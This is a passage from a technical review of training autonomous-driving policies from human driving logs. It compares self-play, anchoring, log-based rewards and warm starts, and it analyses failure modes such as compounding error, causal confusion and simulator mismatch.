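| Self-play, no anchor | none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
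| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

The 30-minute anchor cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds but more than doubled road departures, so the success rate did not change. It mainly improved how the car behaves around people. With an anchor, cars took an average of 64 steps to reach their goals, up from 38. Cars without one arrived sooner because discounting makes an early reward worth more. The anchor also reduced the average distance from the human's position at the same moment from 14.1 to 5.9 m. The score on Waymo's test of realistic traffic rose from 0.680 to 0.725 and did not improve further with more data.

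Collisions also became less violent. The worst impact changed the car's speed by 14.8 m/s without the anchor and 7.4 m/s with it. The paper reports an average speed change of 2.10 m/s for the unanchored policy, but that figure must be wrong or cover different events. The accompanying breakdown puts 23.3% of impacts above 6.7 m/s and 61.6% above 2.2 m/s, which implies an average of at least 2.4 m/s.

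Three other results make the comparison with imitation less one-sided:

- The 30 minutes count only the driving that the anchor imitated. Self-play also used the maps, starting positions and goals of 50,000 recorded scenes, which amount to 125 hours. With only ten scenes, the anchored policy's at-fault collision rate was 14%.
- On the 200 most interactive scenes, the anchored policies had at-fault collisions in 2.1 to 2.8% of runs, and SMART in 2.7%. The lead over imitation on the full dataset therefore disappears where driving is hardest. Self-play without an anchor was still worse, at 4.9%.
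- A policy trained directly against replayed humans collided in only 0.2 to 0.3% of replay scenes, less than any anchored policy. It did worse, at 0.8 to 1.2%, when copies of itself controlled the other cars. Low collision rates against recordings may therefore partly reflect practice against recordings.

The table also shows the best trained policy at each amount of data, and the paper lists a single random seed, so small differences between rows may not be reproducible.

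Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, used a much stronger reference. Theirs is a traffic model with about 3.2 million parameters, trained on the Waymo dataset, and it sees the whole scene. The policy has only 65,000 parameters and sees its own surroundings. Chang and colleagues added a reward for actions that the reference considers likely, and a KL penalty with the two distributions swapped:

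$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|o)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s)\big)$$

The penalty depends on the order in which it compares people and the policy. Suppose people split evenly between braking and overtaking, and the policy brakes 99% of the time. The penalty is 1.61 in Cornelisse and colleagues' order and 0.64 in Chang and colleagues' order. If people brake 99% of the time and the policy splits evenly, the two numbers swap. Cornelisse and colleagues' penalty therefore mainly discourages a policy from dropping things people do, while Chang and colleagues' penalty mainly discourages it from doing things people rarely do.

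After a billion steps, the SPACER policy scored 0.741 on Waymo's realism test, compared with 0.710 for self-play without a reference and 0.766 for the reference model itself. It also ran about ten times faster than the reference model. However, it hardly reduced collisions, with a rate of 3.6% against 3.8%. The KL penalty produced nearly all the gain in realism, and the likelihood reward added little.

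Neither method needs an anchor that drives well. The 30-minute clone succeeded in only 37% of replay scenes, while the policy anchored to it succeeded in 97%. Chang and colleagues shrank their reference model to 0.3 million parameters, which lowered its realism score to 0.636, but the resulting policy still reached 0.732. A warm start from such a weak clone would start the policy with the clone's poor driving ability. An anchor only supplies a preference for human-like actions, and the policy learns to drive through reinforcement learning.

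The anchor also acts throughout training, while loaded weights only set the starting point. Without the penalty, the policy moved steadily away from the anchor for the whole run. A cloned policy might drift in the same way over 20 billion steps, but this experiment can't show whether it would. The anchor and the policy have different structures, so Cornelisse and colleagues could not simply load one network's weights into the other.

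### Turning the logs into a reward

A log can also serve as the standard against which the policy earns its reward. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) replay a recorded scene, let the policy drive the recording car, and score how closely it follows the human:

$$r_t=0.7\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta_t}{3\,\kappa_t}\right)+0.3\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{|v_t-v_t^{\text{human}}|}{4}\right)$$

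δ is the distance between the car and the human's recorded position, and κ is the distance the human moved in the last step. Dividing by κ allows larger errors at higher speeds. A tiny constant, left out here, prevents division by zero when the human is stationary. If δ equals κ and the car is 2 m/s too slow, its reward is 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.61, or about 0.68 out of a maximum of 1.

Rewarding the policy for following the human's recorded path gives it useful feedback at every step, whereas a crash penalty is almost always zero. The method needs log replay because the human's path would no longer be correct if other drivers began to react.

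Canevaro and colleagues trained the same small network, with 2.3 million parameters, in four ways and tested each version on nuPlan's Val14 scenes. The reinforcement learning used PPO and ran for 100 million steps. AIRL learns a reward by training another network to distinguish human driving from the policy's. The combined baseline follows BC-SAC but uses PPO instead of soft actor-critic.

| Training | Val14, log replay | Val14, reactive traffic |
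|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 53.64 | 32.36 |
| AIRL | 51.74 | 58.74 |
| Cloning combined with PPO | 77.19 | 78.05 |
| Distance reward | 90.38 | 86.51 |

The distance reward beat the combined baseline by 13 points under log replay and by 8 points in reactive traffic. With noise added to its actions, the policy trained with the distance reward still scored above 82 in reactive traffic, while a leading imitation planner fell to nearly 40.

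The gain over cloning is less impressive than it looks because this network is unusually bad at cloning. The clone that Selim and colleagues trained scored 82.4 in reactive traffic, 50 points higher than this network's clone. Canevaro and colleagues applied their reward to networks adapted from three established imitation planners and gained 1.3, 5.3 and 3.3 points. The 8-point lead over the combined baseline may also depend on the network being small.

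The reward also includes some driving rules. An episode ends with a penalty of −1 if the car crashes, leaves the road or strays too far from the human's speed. Without the crash rule, the reactive score fell to 79.14, and without the off-road rule it fell to 78.67.

In one ablation, Canevaro and colleagues replaced their reward with the raw distance to the human, essentially the reward Peng and colleagues used to fine-tune their traffic model. The reactive score dropped from 86.51 to 47.58. Pretraining looked indispensable in the study by Peng and colleagues because a model trained from random weights did little better than a constant-velocity rule, but part of the problem may have been that their reward is hard to learn from scratch.

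Like imitation, the distance reward ties the policy to what the recorded driver did, and nearly all of that driving was routine. The policy did poorly on InterPlan, a benchmark that adds construction sites, accidents and jaywalkers to nuPlan scenes. It scored 37 on the official set of 80 scenes, while one of the imitation planners scored 49.

### Using only the maps

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) uses the road maps from the logs but discards the recorded driving. Its simulator loads a real map, places cars at random legal positions and gives each one a random reachable goal. It then adds rule-driven traffic, parked and crashed vehicles, traffic cones, pedestrians who cross outside crossings, and traffic lights with random timing. The simulator can therefore generate an almost unlimited number of scenes from one map, including many that are rare in logs.

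A policy with about 3.5 million parameters starts from random weights and learns by self-play with PPO. Like GIGAFLOW, it trains mostly on the parts of each batch with large advantages. Simulation and training together run at 1.3 million agent steps a second on one server GPU.

The table combines Val14 reactive scores and InterPlan scores from Wu et al. and Canevaro et al. The InterPlan scores are for the official 80 scenes.

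| Planner | Use of recorded driving | Val14, reactive | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraZero | maps only | 94.19 | 70.87 |
| GIGAFLOW | none | 93.8 | – |
| PDM-Closed, hand-written rules | none in training | 92.13 | 42 |
| DriveMLP | reward | 86.51 | 37.07 |
| PlannerRFT | imitation, then reinforcement learning | 84.46 | – |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 82.73 | 25.8 |
| Cloning combined with PPO | imitation in the loss | 78.05 | – |

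TerraZero and GIGAFLOW, the two policies trained without human driving, score highest on Val14. TerraZero leads GIGAFLOW by only 0.4 points, and the warm-started PlannerRFT trails both by almost ten. On InterPlan, TerraZero scores nearly 30 points more than PDM-Closed, probably because its training scenes contain the same kinds of hazard.

PlannerRFT uses a different network from TerraZero and has far less online experience, so these scores can't show what a warm start would have added to TerraZero. Wu and colleagues also adjust the policy's reward weights and vehicle settings for each benchmark without retraining it. Choosing those settings on the test scenes would raise the scores somewhat.

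The results are closer on driving like a person, which is a different aim from driving well. On the 2024 edition of Waymo's realism test, TerraZero scored 0.740 for vehicles, almost matching SPACER's 0.741, and its cars collided in 0.6% of cases, compared with 3.6% for SPACER. It scored lower for pedestrians and cyclists, at 0.688 against SPACER's 0.729. For vehicles, the best of TerraZero's 32 simulated attempts missed the recorded path by 6.1 m on average, compared with 4.1 m for SPACER. Human data still helps where behaviour is hard to describe in rules, as it is for pedestrians.

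The training maps may matter less than one might expect. Wu and colleagues trained separate policies on roads from Waymo, nuPlan and five synthetic CARLA towns, then tested each on the other datasets. Scores depended on the test data and barely on where the training maps came from, though with only about 100 scenes per comparison, the test could have missed modest differences. Cornelisse and colleagues, by contrast, found that policies did much better with more recorded scenes. This is probably because they took starting positions and goals from the logs, so each recording supplied only one situation, while TerraZero generates new ones on every map.

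Wu and colleagues use manual engineering instead of logs. Their reward has separate terms for reaching goals, collisions, road departures, comfort, lane position, speed and reversing, and people had to write rules for each kind of road user that was added. Cornelisse and colleagues present their 30 minutes of human data as a way to avoid that work.

### Does fine-tuning hit a ceiling?

In *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (March 2026), Lian, Wang and colleagues argue that sequential fine-tuning, the usual form of a warm start, has two weaknesses. The policy can drift away from what it learned by imitation and end up worse than it began, and it remains limited by the policy it started from. Alternating between imitation and reinforcement learning, as BC-SAC does, avoids some of the drift, but Lian and colleagues argue that the two objectives then pull the same weights in conflicting directions.

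PaIR-Drive trains two branches separately. The imitation branch learns to output the human's trajectory from camera and lidar data. The reinforcement learning branch starts from the human's trajectory and proposes changes to it, such as moving left or slowing down. It builds a tree of alternatives, a simulator scores them, and the branch learns from the scores using GRPO. There is no human trajectory at inference, so the branch modifies the imitation branch's plan instead, and another network picks the candidate with the best predicted reward. The reinforcement learning branch doesn't need retraining when the imitation model changes.

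PaIR-Drive scored 91.2 on version 1 of NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses real recordings to evaluate short planned trajectories, and 87.9 on version 2. Lian and colleagues also let the branch modify the human drivers' own trajectories. On version 1, this raised the average score from 94.7 to 95.5, almost entirely because the car made faster progress. On version 2 scenes where the human scored below 80, the score rose from 50.0 to 60.8, mainly because the car kept to its lane better and ran fewer red lights.

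These results show that the branch can improve a given plan. They are weaker evidence about drift, because in NAVSIM the car doesn't have to continue driving from where its errors put it, and other road users do not react. The training reward also covers much of what the benchmark measures, including safety, staying on the road, progress and comfort. The method also remains partly tied to imitation, since in use every candidate is a modification of the imitation branch's plan.

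The driving studies in the previous section offer some support for both complaints. CLEAR's policy scored below its frozen starting model after 10 million samples. In CRAFT, the three planners finished in the same order as they started, and none gained more than five points. However, Harmel and colleagues cut their clone's failures 20-fold with 2 billion steps of PPO. If enough practice removes a ceiling, that ceiling comes from the training budget rather than from warm-starting itself.

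### The cost of a step

The budgets in these experiments differ by factors of thousands. The table gives the speed of each training run and how long it would take to run 20 billion steps, the number Cornelisse and colleagues used. The hardware ranges from one consumer GPU for spiced self-play to 40 GPUs for CLEAR.

| Training run | Network that learns | Steps per second | Time for 20 billion steps |
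|---|---|---|---|
| TerraZero, one server GPU | 3.5 million parameters | 1,300,000 | 4.3 hours |
| Spiced self-play | 650,000 parameters | 370,000 | 15 hours |
| SPACER | 65,000 parameters, plus a large reference model | 6,000–12,000 | 20–40 days |
| DriveMLP | 2.3 million parameters | 930 | 250 days |
| CLEAR, warm-started from cameras | small correction to a large frozen model | 190 | 3.3 years |

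When 20 billion simulated steps take less than a day, starting from a cloned policy saves little time, and the logs are more useful as an anchor. At CLEAR's speed, a run of that length from random weights is impractical. The value of a warm start therefore seems to depend mainly on how long each simulated step takes, which increases with the size of the network as well as the simulator's workload. SPACER's policy is tiny, but it loses some of its speed advantage because a large reference model runs alongside it during training. Chang and colleagues also attribute the slow training to their simulator's lack of multi-GPU support.

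DriveMLP trained at under 1,000 steps a second and still did well from random weights, because a dense reward, which gives feedback at every step, let it finish training in 100 million steps. A dense reward from the logs can thus make up for a slow simulator without a warm start, at least for a small network that receives positions and speeds. Canevaro and colleagues did not try this reward on a camera-based policy. RAD did train a camera-based policy, and it combined a warm start with continued imitation.

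Even camera-based policies can now be trained without cloning human drivers. *TerraTransfer* (2026) trains a small policy by self-play in the TerraZero simulator, using nuPlan's maps but none of its recorded driving. It then transfers that policy's skill to a network that works from images, again without human demonstrations. The self-play stage uses no images, so reinforcement learning avoids the rendering and the large vision network that slow each step of camera-based training. Rowe and colleagues also trained a camera-based student from a small teacher. A warm start from logs now competes with this kind of teacher, which can demonstrate a recovery from any position the student reaches, while a log records only what one driver did.

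## How can a policy learned from logs fail in live traffic?

Online training in simulation removes most failures caused by small driving errors building up, and it reduces those caused by the policy relying on a misleading cue. Other failures come from the simulated traffic, the habits of the recorded drivers, or differences between the simulator and the road. More practice in the same simulator doesn't fix these and can make some of them worse.

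### Small errors add up

Suppose a cloned policy points the car one degree off the direction of its lane at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The car then moves about 0.26 m sideways every second. A car 2 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.75 m to spare on each side, so it reaches the lane marking in just under three seconds. Recorded drivers seldom drift over a marking, so the policy has few examples to learn from and has to guess what to do there. Its next error is then likely to be larger, a problem called compounding error.

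Canevaro and colleagues cite a standard bound on how much worse than the human a clone can do:

$$J(\pi^{*})-J(\pi)\;\le\;2\,T^{2}\,\epsilon$$

Here π* is the human driver, π is the clone, T is the number of decisions in the drive, and ε is the clone's error rate in situations from the logs. The square appears because the clone has T chances to make a first mistake and, in the worst case, gets every later decision wrong. If a policy also learns from the states its own driving leads to, the bound shrinks to Tε. With 90 decisions and an error rate of 0.001, the two bounds are 16.2 and 0.09. Both are worst-case bounds, and a clone that recovers from small mistakes does much better than the first.

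Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *AETHER*) measured how a planner performs away from the recorded path. Their simulator rebuilds recorded drives as 3D scenes and renders what the car's sensors would pick up from nearby positions. UniAD, a camera-based planner trained by imitation, scored 0.52 out of 1 when it started on the recorded path and 0.25 when it started 3 m to the side. UniAD's object detector kept at least 94% of its accuracy up to that offset, so missed vehicles don't explain the drop, although other parts of its perception may have become less accurate.

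Online training addresses this problem directly because the policy practises in the states its own errors lead to. This fits the earlier noise test, which barely lowered the score of Canevaro and colleagues' DriveMLP policy but roughly halved an imitation planner's score. Half of that planner's training examples started from a disturbed position and showed a recovery, so practice in simulation seems to work better than adding artificial recoveries to the logs. DriveMLP still overshoots some turns into the opposite lane, brakes late for obstacles and misses short gaps at junctions.

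### Learning from the wrong cue

A policy can also match the logs by acting on a cue that accompanies the right action without causing it, a problem called causal confusion. For example, when a light turns green, the cars in neighbouring lanes usually move off at about the same time as the recorded driver, so a network that goes when its neighbours go will fit the logs almost as well as one that goes when the light is green.

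*SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye et al., 2021) found this fault in a planner cloned from Lyft's driving logs. The paper tested the planner under log replay, and then among simulated road users that were controlled by a neural network and could respond to the planner. The table shows how many errors the planner made.

| Error | Log replay | Reactive simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Hit from behind | 60 | 2 |
| Side collision | 4 | 9 |
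| Front collision | 2 | 2 |
| Too passive | 32 | 124 |

Some of the rear collisions under replay happened because the planner drove slightly slower than the human had, and others because it failed to start at a green light and the recorded car behind drove into it. In reactive simulation, the car behind waits, so the second kind becomes a case of passiveness. But even if all 60 rear collisions had turned into passiveness, 32 cases of passiveness would still be new. Bergamini and colleagues looked at the scenes and found that the planner would not start at a junction while the cars around it stood still. Log replay hides this fault because the recorded neighbours always move off on time.

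The count of 124 may overstate the problem on real roads. The simulated drivers had also learned by imitation and showed the same fault, so in some scenes the cars may have been waiting for each other, whereas a human in the other car would have driven off.

The car's own motion is another misleading cue. People rarely change speed abruptly, so the current speed and acceleration predict the next recorded action well, and a network can learn simply to carry on as before. Canevaro and colleagues trained networks with and without this information and scored them on nuPlan's Val14 scenes under log replay:

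| Network and training | Without own motion | With own motion |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, cloning | 54.90 | 53.64 |
| Transformer, cloning | 61.25 | 54.76 |
| Small network, reinforcement learning | 78.79 | 90.38 |

The extra information made both clones worse but greatly improved the policy trained online. This fits the idea that online training teaches a policy how to use information about its speed, since a policy that just keeps doing what it was doing soon crashes or misses a turn. The evidence is indirect, though, and the small clone lost only about one point.

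Online training can't correct every false correlation a policy learns from logs. For example, a policy may have learned to wait for neighbouring cars to move before it starts at a green light. If the training traffic is a replay, those cars still move off at the right moment, so waiting for them still works. The mistake shows up only in traffic where other cars may stay put.

### Recorded cars that cannot brake

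Li and colleagues ran four planners through 656 pairs of episodes to see how much log replay distorts a test. One episode in each pair used replayed traffic, and the other used vehicles that follow their recorded paths but brake for obstacles. They counted a collision as the planner's fault unless its car was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

| Planner | At fault, replay | At fault, reactive | Not at fault, replay | Not at fault, reactive |
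|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

Reactive traffic removed nearly all the collisions that weren't the planner's fault. Almost all of these (98%) were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking by the planner, at more than 4 m/s². Driving a little slower than the human was usually enough to cause one. Li and colleagues say that replay also undercounts the collisions that planners cause, but the rise in their figures, from 113 in replay to 139 in reactive traffic, could be due to chance.

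Counting all collisions, rather than only at-fault ones, can reverse a comparison between policies. VAD had the fewest total collisions under replay (70, against 78 to 82 for the others), but the most at-fault collisions in both kinds of traffic.

### How replay teaches a critic that caution is dangerous

These collisions only distort the score in a test, but in training they become rewards that the critic learns from. Suppose a recorded driver passed a parked van at 10 m/s with another car 20 m behind. The policy slows to 6 m/s in case someone steps out from behind the van. The replayed car behind hits the policy's car five seconds later, so slowing down earns about −0.61, like the crash in the running example.

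In replay, a policy that holds the human driver's speed always earns 0. Every other road user's recorded movement already fits the human's timing, so copying that timing exactly is the safest thing the policy can do. The values might be quite different on a real road. If someone steps out once in 200 passes and a car at the human's speed can't stop, holding speed is worth about −0.003, while slowing down is worth 0 because the driver behind brakes.

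The critic therefore ranks the two actions in the wrong order, and its error is about 200 times the real difference between them. Because its inputs include the following car, it learns that slowing down is bad specifically when someone is behind. An actor that follows this critic will slow down less often, even if it began as a careful clone. *DRARL* (2025) argues more generally that training among replayed road users fits a policy to one trajectory, which "may be more dangerous".

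The reward that Lu and colleagues use has this weakness, since it falls whenever another vehicle comes within a metre, regardless of which vehicle is approaching the other. In one of their examples, a policy trained by reinforcement learning alone slows in a junction and a replayed car hits it from behind. BC-SAC, which also imitates human drivers, keeps its speed and avoids the collision. Replay can't show whether slowing would have caused a collision in real traffic, where the driver behind might have reacted. Lu and colleagues limit the problem by using ten-second scenes and a behaviour-cloning term that keeps the policy close to the recorded path. Staying close to that path keeps the simulation realistic, but it also discourages the policy from driving more cautiously than the human did.

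The usual response is to count only at-fault collisions, which changed which policy looked safer in tests by Cornelisse and colleagues. A self-play policy anchored to ten minutes of human driving collided in 3.9% of replayed scenes, compared with 2.7% for self-play without an anchor. Counting only at-fault collisions, the rate was 1.4% for the anchored policy and 2.1% for the other. The anchored cars drove more slowly, so recorded cars probably ran into them more often.

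A reward can use the same rule and penalize the policy only for collisions it causes. This keeps the critic from penalizing caution, but it also lets the policy brake for no reason without penalty, because the rule never blames a car that is hit from behind. The rule also blames some drivers who are not at fault. Cornelisse and colleagues describe replayed cars that cut into the policy's lane so abruptly that it could hardly have avoided them.

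### What reactive traffic changes

Reactive traffic removes the cause of these false collisions but introduces other distortions. In nuPlan's reactive mode, as in Waymax, vehicles follow the intelligent driver model. Pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements because, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, their behaviour is too uncooperative to model easily. The table gives the scores that Canevaro and colleagues list for four imitation planners and for DriveMLP, which learned by reinforcement learning under log replay.

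| Planner | Val14, replay | Val14, reactive | Test14-Hard, replay | Test14-Hard, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 76.95 | 69.70 | 61.61 |
| PLUTO, without rule-based refinement | 88.89 | 78.11 | 70.03 | 59.74 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 82.80 | 75.99 | 69.22 |
| Flow Planner | 90.43 | 83.31 | 76.47 | 70.42 |
| DriveMLP | 90.38 | 86.51 | 76.68 | 74.50 |

The imitation planners lose 6 to 11 points when other cars react to the planner instead of following a recording, compared with 2 to 4 for DriveMLP. DriveMLP and Flow Planner are nearly tied on Val14 under replay, but DriveMLP leads by 3.2 points in reactive traffic. Canevaro and colleagues suspect that imitation planners rely on links between other cars' movements and the right action that hold only while those cars follow the recording. Practice seems to weaken that reliance, even in replayed traffic.

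However, a higher score in reactive traffic doesn't necessarily mean better driving among people. Canevaro and colleagues also replayed the human driver's recorded path in reactive traffic, and it scored only 82.02, lower than DriveMLP. The path suited the real traffic that day, but the simulated drivers behave differently, and a replayed path can't adapt to them as a person would.

Learned traffic models are an alternative to a fixed formula. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) finds that they cause far fewer collisions than log replay when the tested car departs from the log. But the models that match the recordings most closely don't always react best. MTR matched recorded paths less closely than CTG, yet it had fewer collisions and dangerously close approaches with the tested car. Traffic models that learn by imitation have the same problem as cloned drivers, because the logs don't show how people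 respond to a car that behaves strangely.

Reactive traffic may also produce slightly better training data. *SimScale* (2025) trains planners on simulated situations that logs rarely show, such as drifting off-centre or nearly hitting another vehicle. Its planner scored 44.4 on a set of hard scenes when trained with reactive traffic, despite having fewer simulated examples, and 43.7 with replayed traffic. With a larger image network, the scores were 46.7 and 45.6 respectively. However, training against drivers who always make room risks the problem Fu and colleagues found in Waymax, where the policy stopped learning to avoid collisions itself.

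### Bad habits and missing situations

Human drivers make mistakes, and cloning copies them. In NAVSIM, which uses human driving as its expert data, Lian and colleagues found a driver in Singapore travelling the wrong way in the opposite lane and one in Las Vegas turning left against a traffic light. Such errors are a minority, since the human drivers average 90.3 out of 100 on NAVSIM's second version. In the scenes where they scored below 80, they averaged 70.4 for obeying traffic lights and 46.2 for keeping to their lane. Some of the low lane scores may reflect harmless driving, such as going around a parked vehicle.

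Online training corrects a bad habit only if the reward penalises it. If the reward favours progress but ignores traffic lights, training could even strengthen a clone's rare habit of running red lights, because doing so saves time. Lu and colleagues penalise only collisions and leaving the road. Among the failures they sorted by cause, seven of 40 for BC-SAC involved encroaching on another lane, compared with none of 40 for MGAIL. Marvi and colleagues note that their policies don't necessarily keep to their lanes or respect right of way, because the reward has no terms for this. Keeping a cloning term or a human anchor passes on good driving habits that are hard to write into a reward, but it passes on bad ones too.

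Writing every rule into the reward doesn't fully solve the problem. Canevaro and colleagues give the example of making way for an emergency vehicle, which may require leaving the lane or, where the law allows it, passing a red light. A reward with fixed penalties for these actions would teach the policy to stay where it is.

Logs also contain few examples of some situations. Lian and colleagues cite a figure of 73.9% for the share of straight driving in nuScenes, another public driving dataset. The cloning loss is an average over all examples, so a network can have a low loss and still handle turns badly.

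It is harder to show that a particular gap in the logs causes a particular failure. nuPlan's training data lack one type of scene that appears in its test set, starting a left turn. In reactive traffic, DriveMLP scored 74.1 on those scenes against 86.5 overall, and Diffusion Planner scored 72.5 against 83.0. But they also scored low on starting a right turn (76.4 for DriveMLP and 68.6 for Diffusion Planner), which Canevaro and colleagues don't list as missing, so turns may simply be hard.

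Emergencies that the policy doesn't cause are the most serious gap in its training. The policy causes many crashes during online training and learns to avoid them. But it encounters a falling cyclist or a driver running a red light only if the log contains one or someone adds it to the simulator, as TerraZero does with accidents and jaywalking pedestrians.

### Moving to another dataset

In October 2026, Marvi and colleagues published the most direct recent test of how driving policies perform in a new place. They trained policies by self-play on Waymo scenes and tested them unchanged on nuPlan and Argoverse 2. The table compares ordinary self-play with their version, in which half the cars try to make their neighbours uncertain. Figures are averages over four training runs.

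| Test scenes | Method | Score | Collisions | Off road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 10,000 scenes | ordinary | 99.29% | 1.92% | 0.87% |
| | uncertainty-driven | 99.41% | 2.25% | 1.13% |
| nuPlan Val14 | ordinary | 97.97% | 9.61% | 1.36% |
| | uncertainty-driven | 99.12% | 9.53% | 1.15% |
| Argoverse 2, 24,988 scenes | ordinary | 78.03% | 9.66% | 30.07% |
| | uncertainty-driven | 82.39% | 9.84% | 26.67% |

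Marvi and colleagues define the score as reaching the goal without a collision, but a policy that collides in 9.5% of cases can't also reach 99.1% of its goals without a collision. The two columns must measure different things, so either could mislead on its own. A second cause of the jump in collisions is that the policy controlled every car in the Waymo test but only one car in the other two, where the replayed traffic couldn't brake for it. Marvi and colleagues think the comparison between methods is still meaningful.

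The off-road rates on Argoverse 2 are mostly an artefact of the map. The dataset doesn't mark road edges, so Marvi and colleagues used the outline of the drivable area instead. The outline cuts diagonally across open junctions, so the test counts legal turns there as leaving the road.

The score on Argoverse 2 is still 17 to 21 points lower than on Waymo. The standard deviation between the four runs of ordinary self-play also grew, from 0.08 points on Waymo to 0.57 on nuPlan and 2.79 on Argoverse 2. Policies that score almost the same on Waymo can therefore differ by several points on another dataset, so Waymo scores alone aren't enough to choose between them.

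Neither policy learned from human driving, so this study measures how well skill learned in a simulator carries over to new maps and scenes. A cloned policy would also bring local driving habits with it. The V-Max policy that did much worse on Waymo than on nuPlan also learned without imitation, so the problem isn't specific to cloning. The obvious remedy would be to train online with scenes from the new place, which requires maps more than recorded driving.

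A policy that can recognise unfamiliar situations could at least slow down or ask for help. Marvi and colleagues estimate uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the answers differ. On Waymo, the failure rate was 15.0% in the most uncertain tenth of cases and 1.0% in the least uncertain tenth. They checked the estimate only on Waymo scenes, so it is unclear whether it would work in a new city.

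### Errors in the simulated car

A warm-started policy can also learn things that are true only of the simulated car. In *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026) studied this with two simulators. They recorded eight hours of driving in BeamNG.tech, which models tyres and suspension in detail but is very slow. They fitted three models to the recordings and used each one to train a steering and acceleration policy in a fast simulator with Waymo scenes. They then tested the policies on a race track in BeamNG.tech.

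| Model of the car | Prediction error after one second | Average change in steering per step |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle model | 0.54 m | 0.018 |
| Physics-based network | 0.33 m | 0.007 |
| Transformer | 0.21 m | 0.034 |

All three policies stayed within about 9 cm of the intended path on average, but the one trained in the transformer model steered most jerkily, even though that model predicted the car's motion best. Gu and colleagues suggest that a very flexible model contains small errors that reinforcement learning exploits, producing a policy whose behavior works only inside that model.

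Conditions missing from training hurt performance more. With seven patches of ice on the track, a policy trained with the physics-based network on dry asphalt alone lost control after 30% of the lap on average. Adding a learned correction and training on both asphalt and ice raised this to 83%, but giving that policy a label for the surface it was on cut the distance to 29%. Gu and colleagues think the policy came to depend on how the learned model behaved for each label, which didn't match the car's behavior in BeamNG.tech. Without the label, it had to react to the car's actual sliding and turning.

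The bicycle model used in much of the research on logs assumes that the tyres never slip sideways, so a policy trained online with that model never practises recovering from a skid. Gu and colleagues tested transfer from one simulator to another, so the gap to a real car could be larger.

### Errors in what the car sees

Policies that take positions and speeds as input usually train on tracks that software cleaned up after recording. A real car has to track other vehicles live, so it gets positions that lag, jump or disappear. Canevaro and colleagues write that the transfer of such planners from simulation to the road has "yet to be fully realized".

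Camera-based policies face a different mismatch, between real and rendered images. Li and colleagues tested UniAD's object detection on real images and on images rendered from the same recorded positions. Accuracy fell about 30%, from 0.380 to 0.265, on the rendered images, even though their renderer was the best of those they tested. A policy that trains online on rendered images therefore detects objects less accurately in training than it will on the road.

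The images get worse as the car leaves the recorded path, so a policy could learn to treat blur as a sign that it has drifted, another case of causal confusion. Li and colleagues count a moment as trustworthy only if the car is within 2 or 3 m of the recorded path, depending on the planner, and within 10 degrees of the recorded heading. In reactive traffic, only 64% of the at-fault collisions happened at trustworthy moments. Either the planner or the degraded images could have caused the others.

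### Behaviour that suits only simulated partners

Self-play removes the need for replayed traffic, but the policy then adapts to copies of itself. Cars trained together can develop habits that no person would expect, such as driving fast through narrow gaps because the other car always keeps to its path. Cornelisse and colleagues found that a policy trained by self-play without human data collided in 1.0% of scenes among copies of itself and in 2.7% among recorded humans. On average, it was 13.3 m ahead of or behind the human's position along the road and 2.4 m to the side, so most of the difference came from timing.

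Anchoring the policy to 30 minutes of human driving cut these distances to 5.6 m and 1.3 m. The anchored policy collided in 0.2% of scenes when driving among copies of itself and in 2.0% when driving among recorded humans. Some of the latter collisions were the fault of recorded cars, which couldn't brake, but the policy was at fault in 0.7% of scenes, more than three times its total collision rate among copies. Human data therefore reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it. Live drivers, unlike recorded ones, may also respond to an unfamiliar car by yielding, hesitating or testing it. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how far their results apply on real roads.

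### Why good open-loop scores do not settle this

An open-loop test gives the policy a recorded moment, compares its output with what the human did next, and then moves on to another recorded moment. In this section's first example, a heading error of one degree puts the car 2.6 cm from the human's position after a tenth of a second, which looks negligible. The test then starts again from the human's path, so the error never grows into the drift towards the lane marking.

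A policy with causal confusion can also score well on open-loop tests. If it keeps doing what it was doing, or moves off when nearby vehicles do, it matches the recorded driver at most moments. One disastrous decision among 10,000 good ones hardly changes the average score. Nobody in the recording responds to the policy, so the test doesn't measure how it interacts with other drivers. And if the test scenes come from the same cities as the training data, a good score isn't evidence that the policy will drive well elsewhere.

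A policy can drive well and still score poorly on an open-loop test, because the test penalizes it for braking earlier than the human did or choosing a different safe path. GIGAFLOW's policy, for example, strayed further from the recorded paths than a behavior-cloned policy did but collided far less often.

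## What has been tried on real vehicles, and how was it kept safe?

Published experiments that continue reinforcement learning on a real vehicle have used model cars or closed tracks, not public traffic. Other projects train a policy in simulation, fix its weights and let it drive a real vehicle, usually on a test track or a short route at low speed. Both kinds are rare. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that the overwhelming majority of deep reinforcement learning studies on driving use only simulation. Licences are another obstacle, as Waymo forbids anyone to operate a vehicle with a model trained on its public logs.

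### Training that continues on the vehicle

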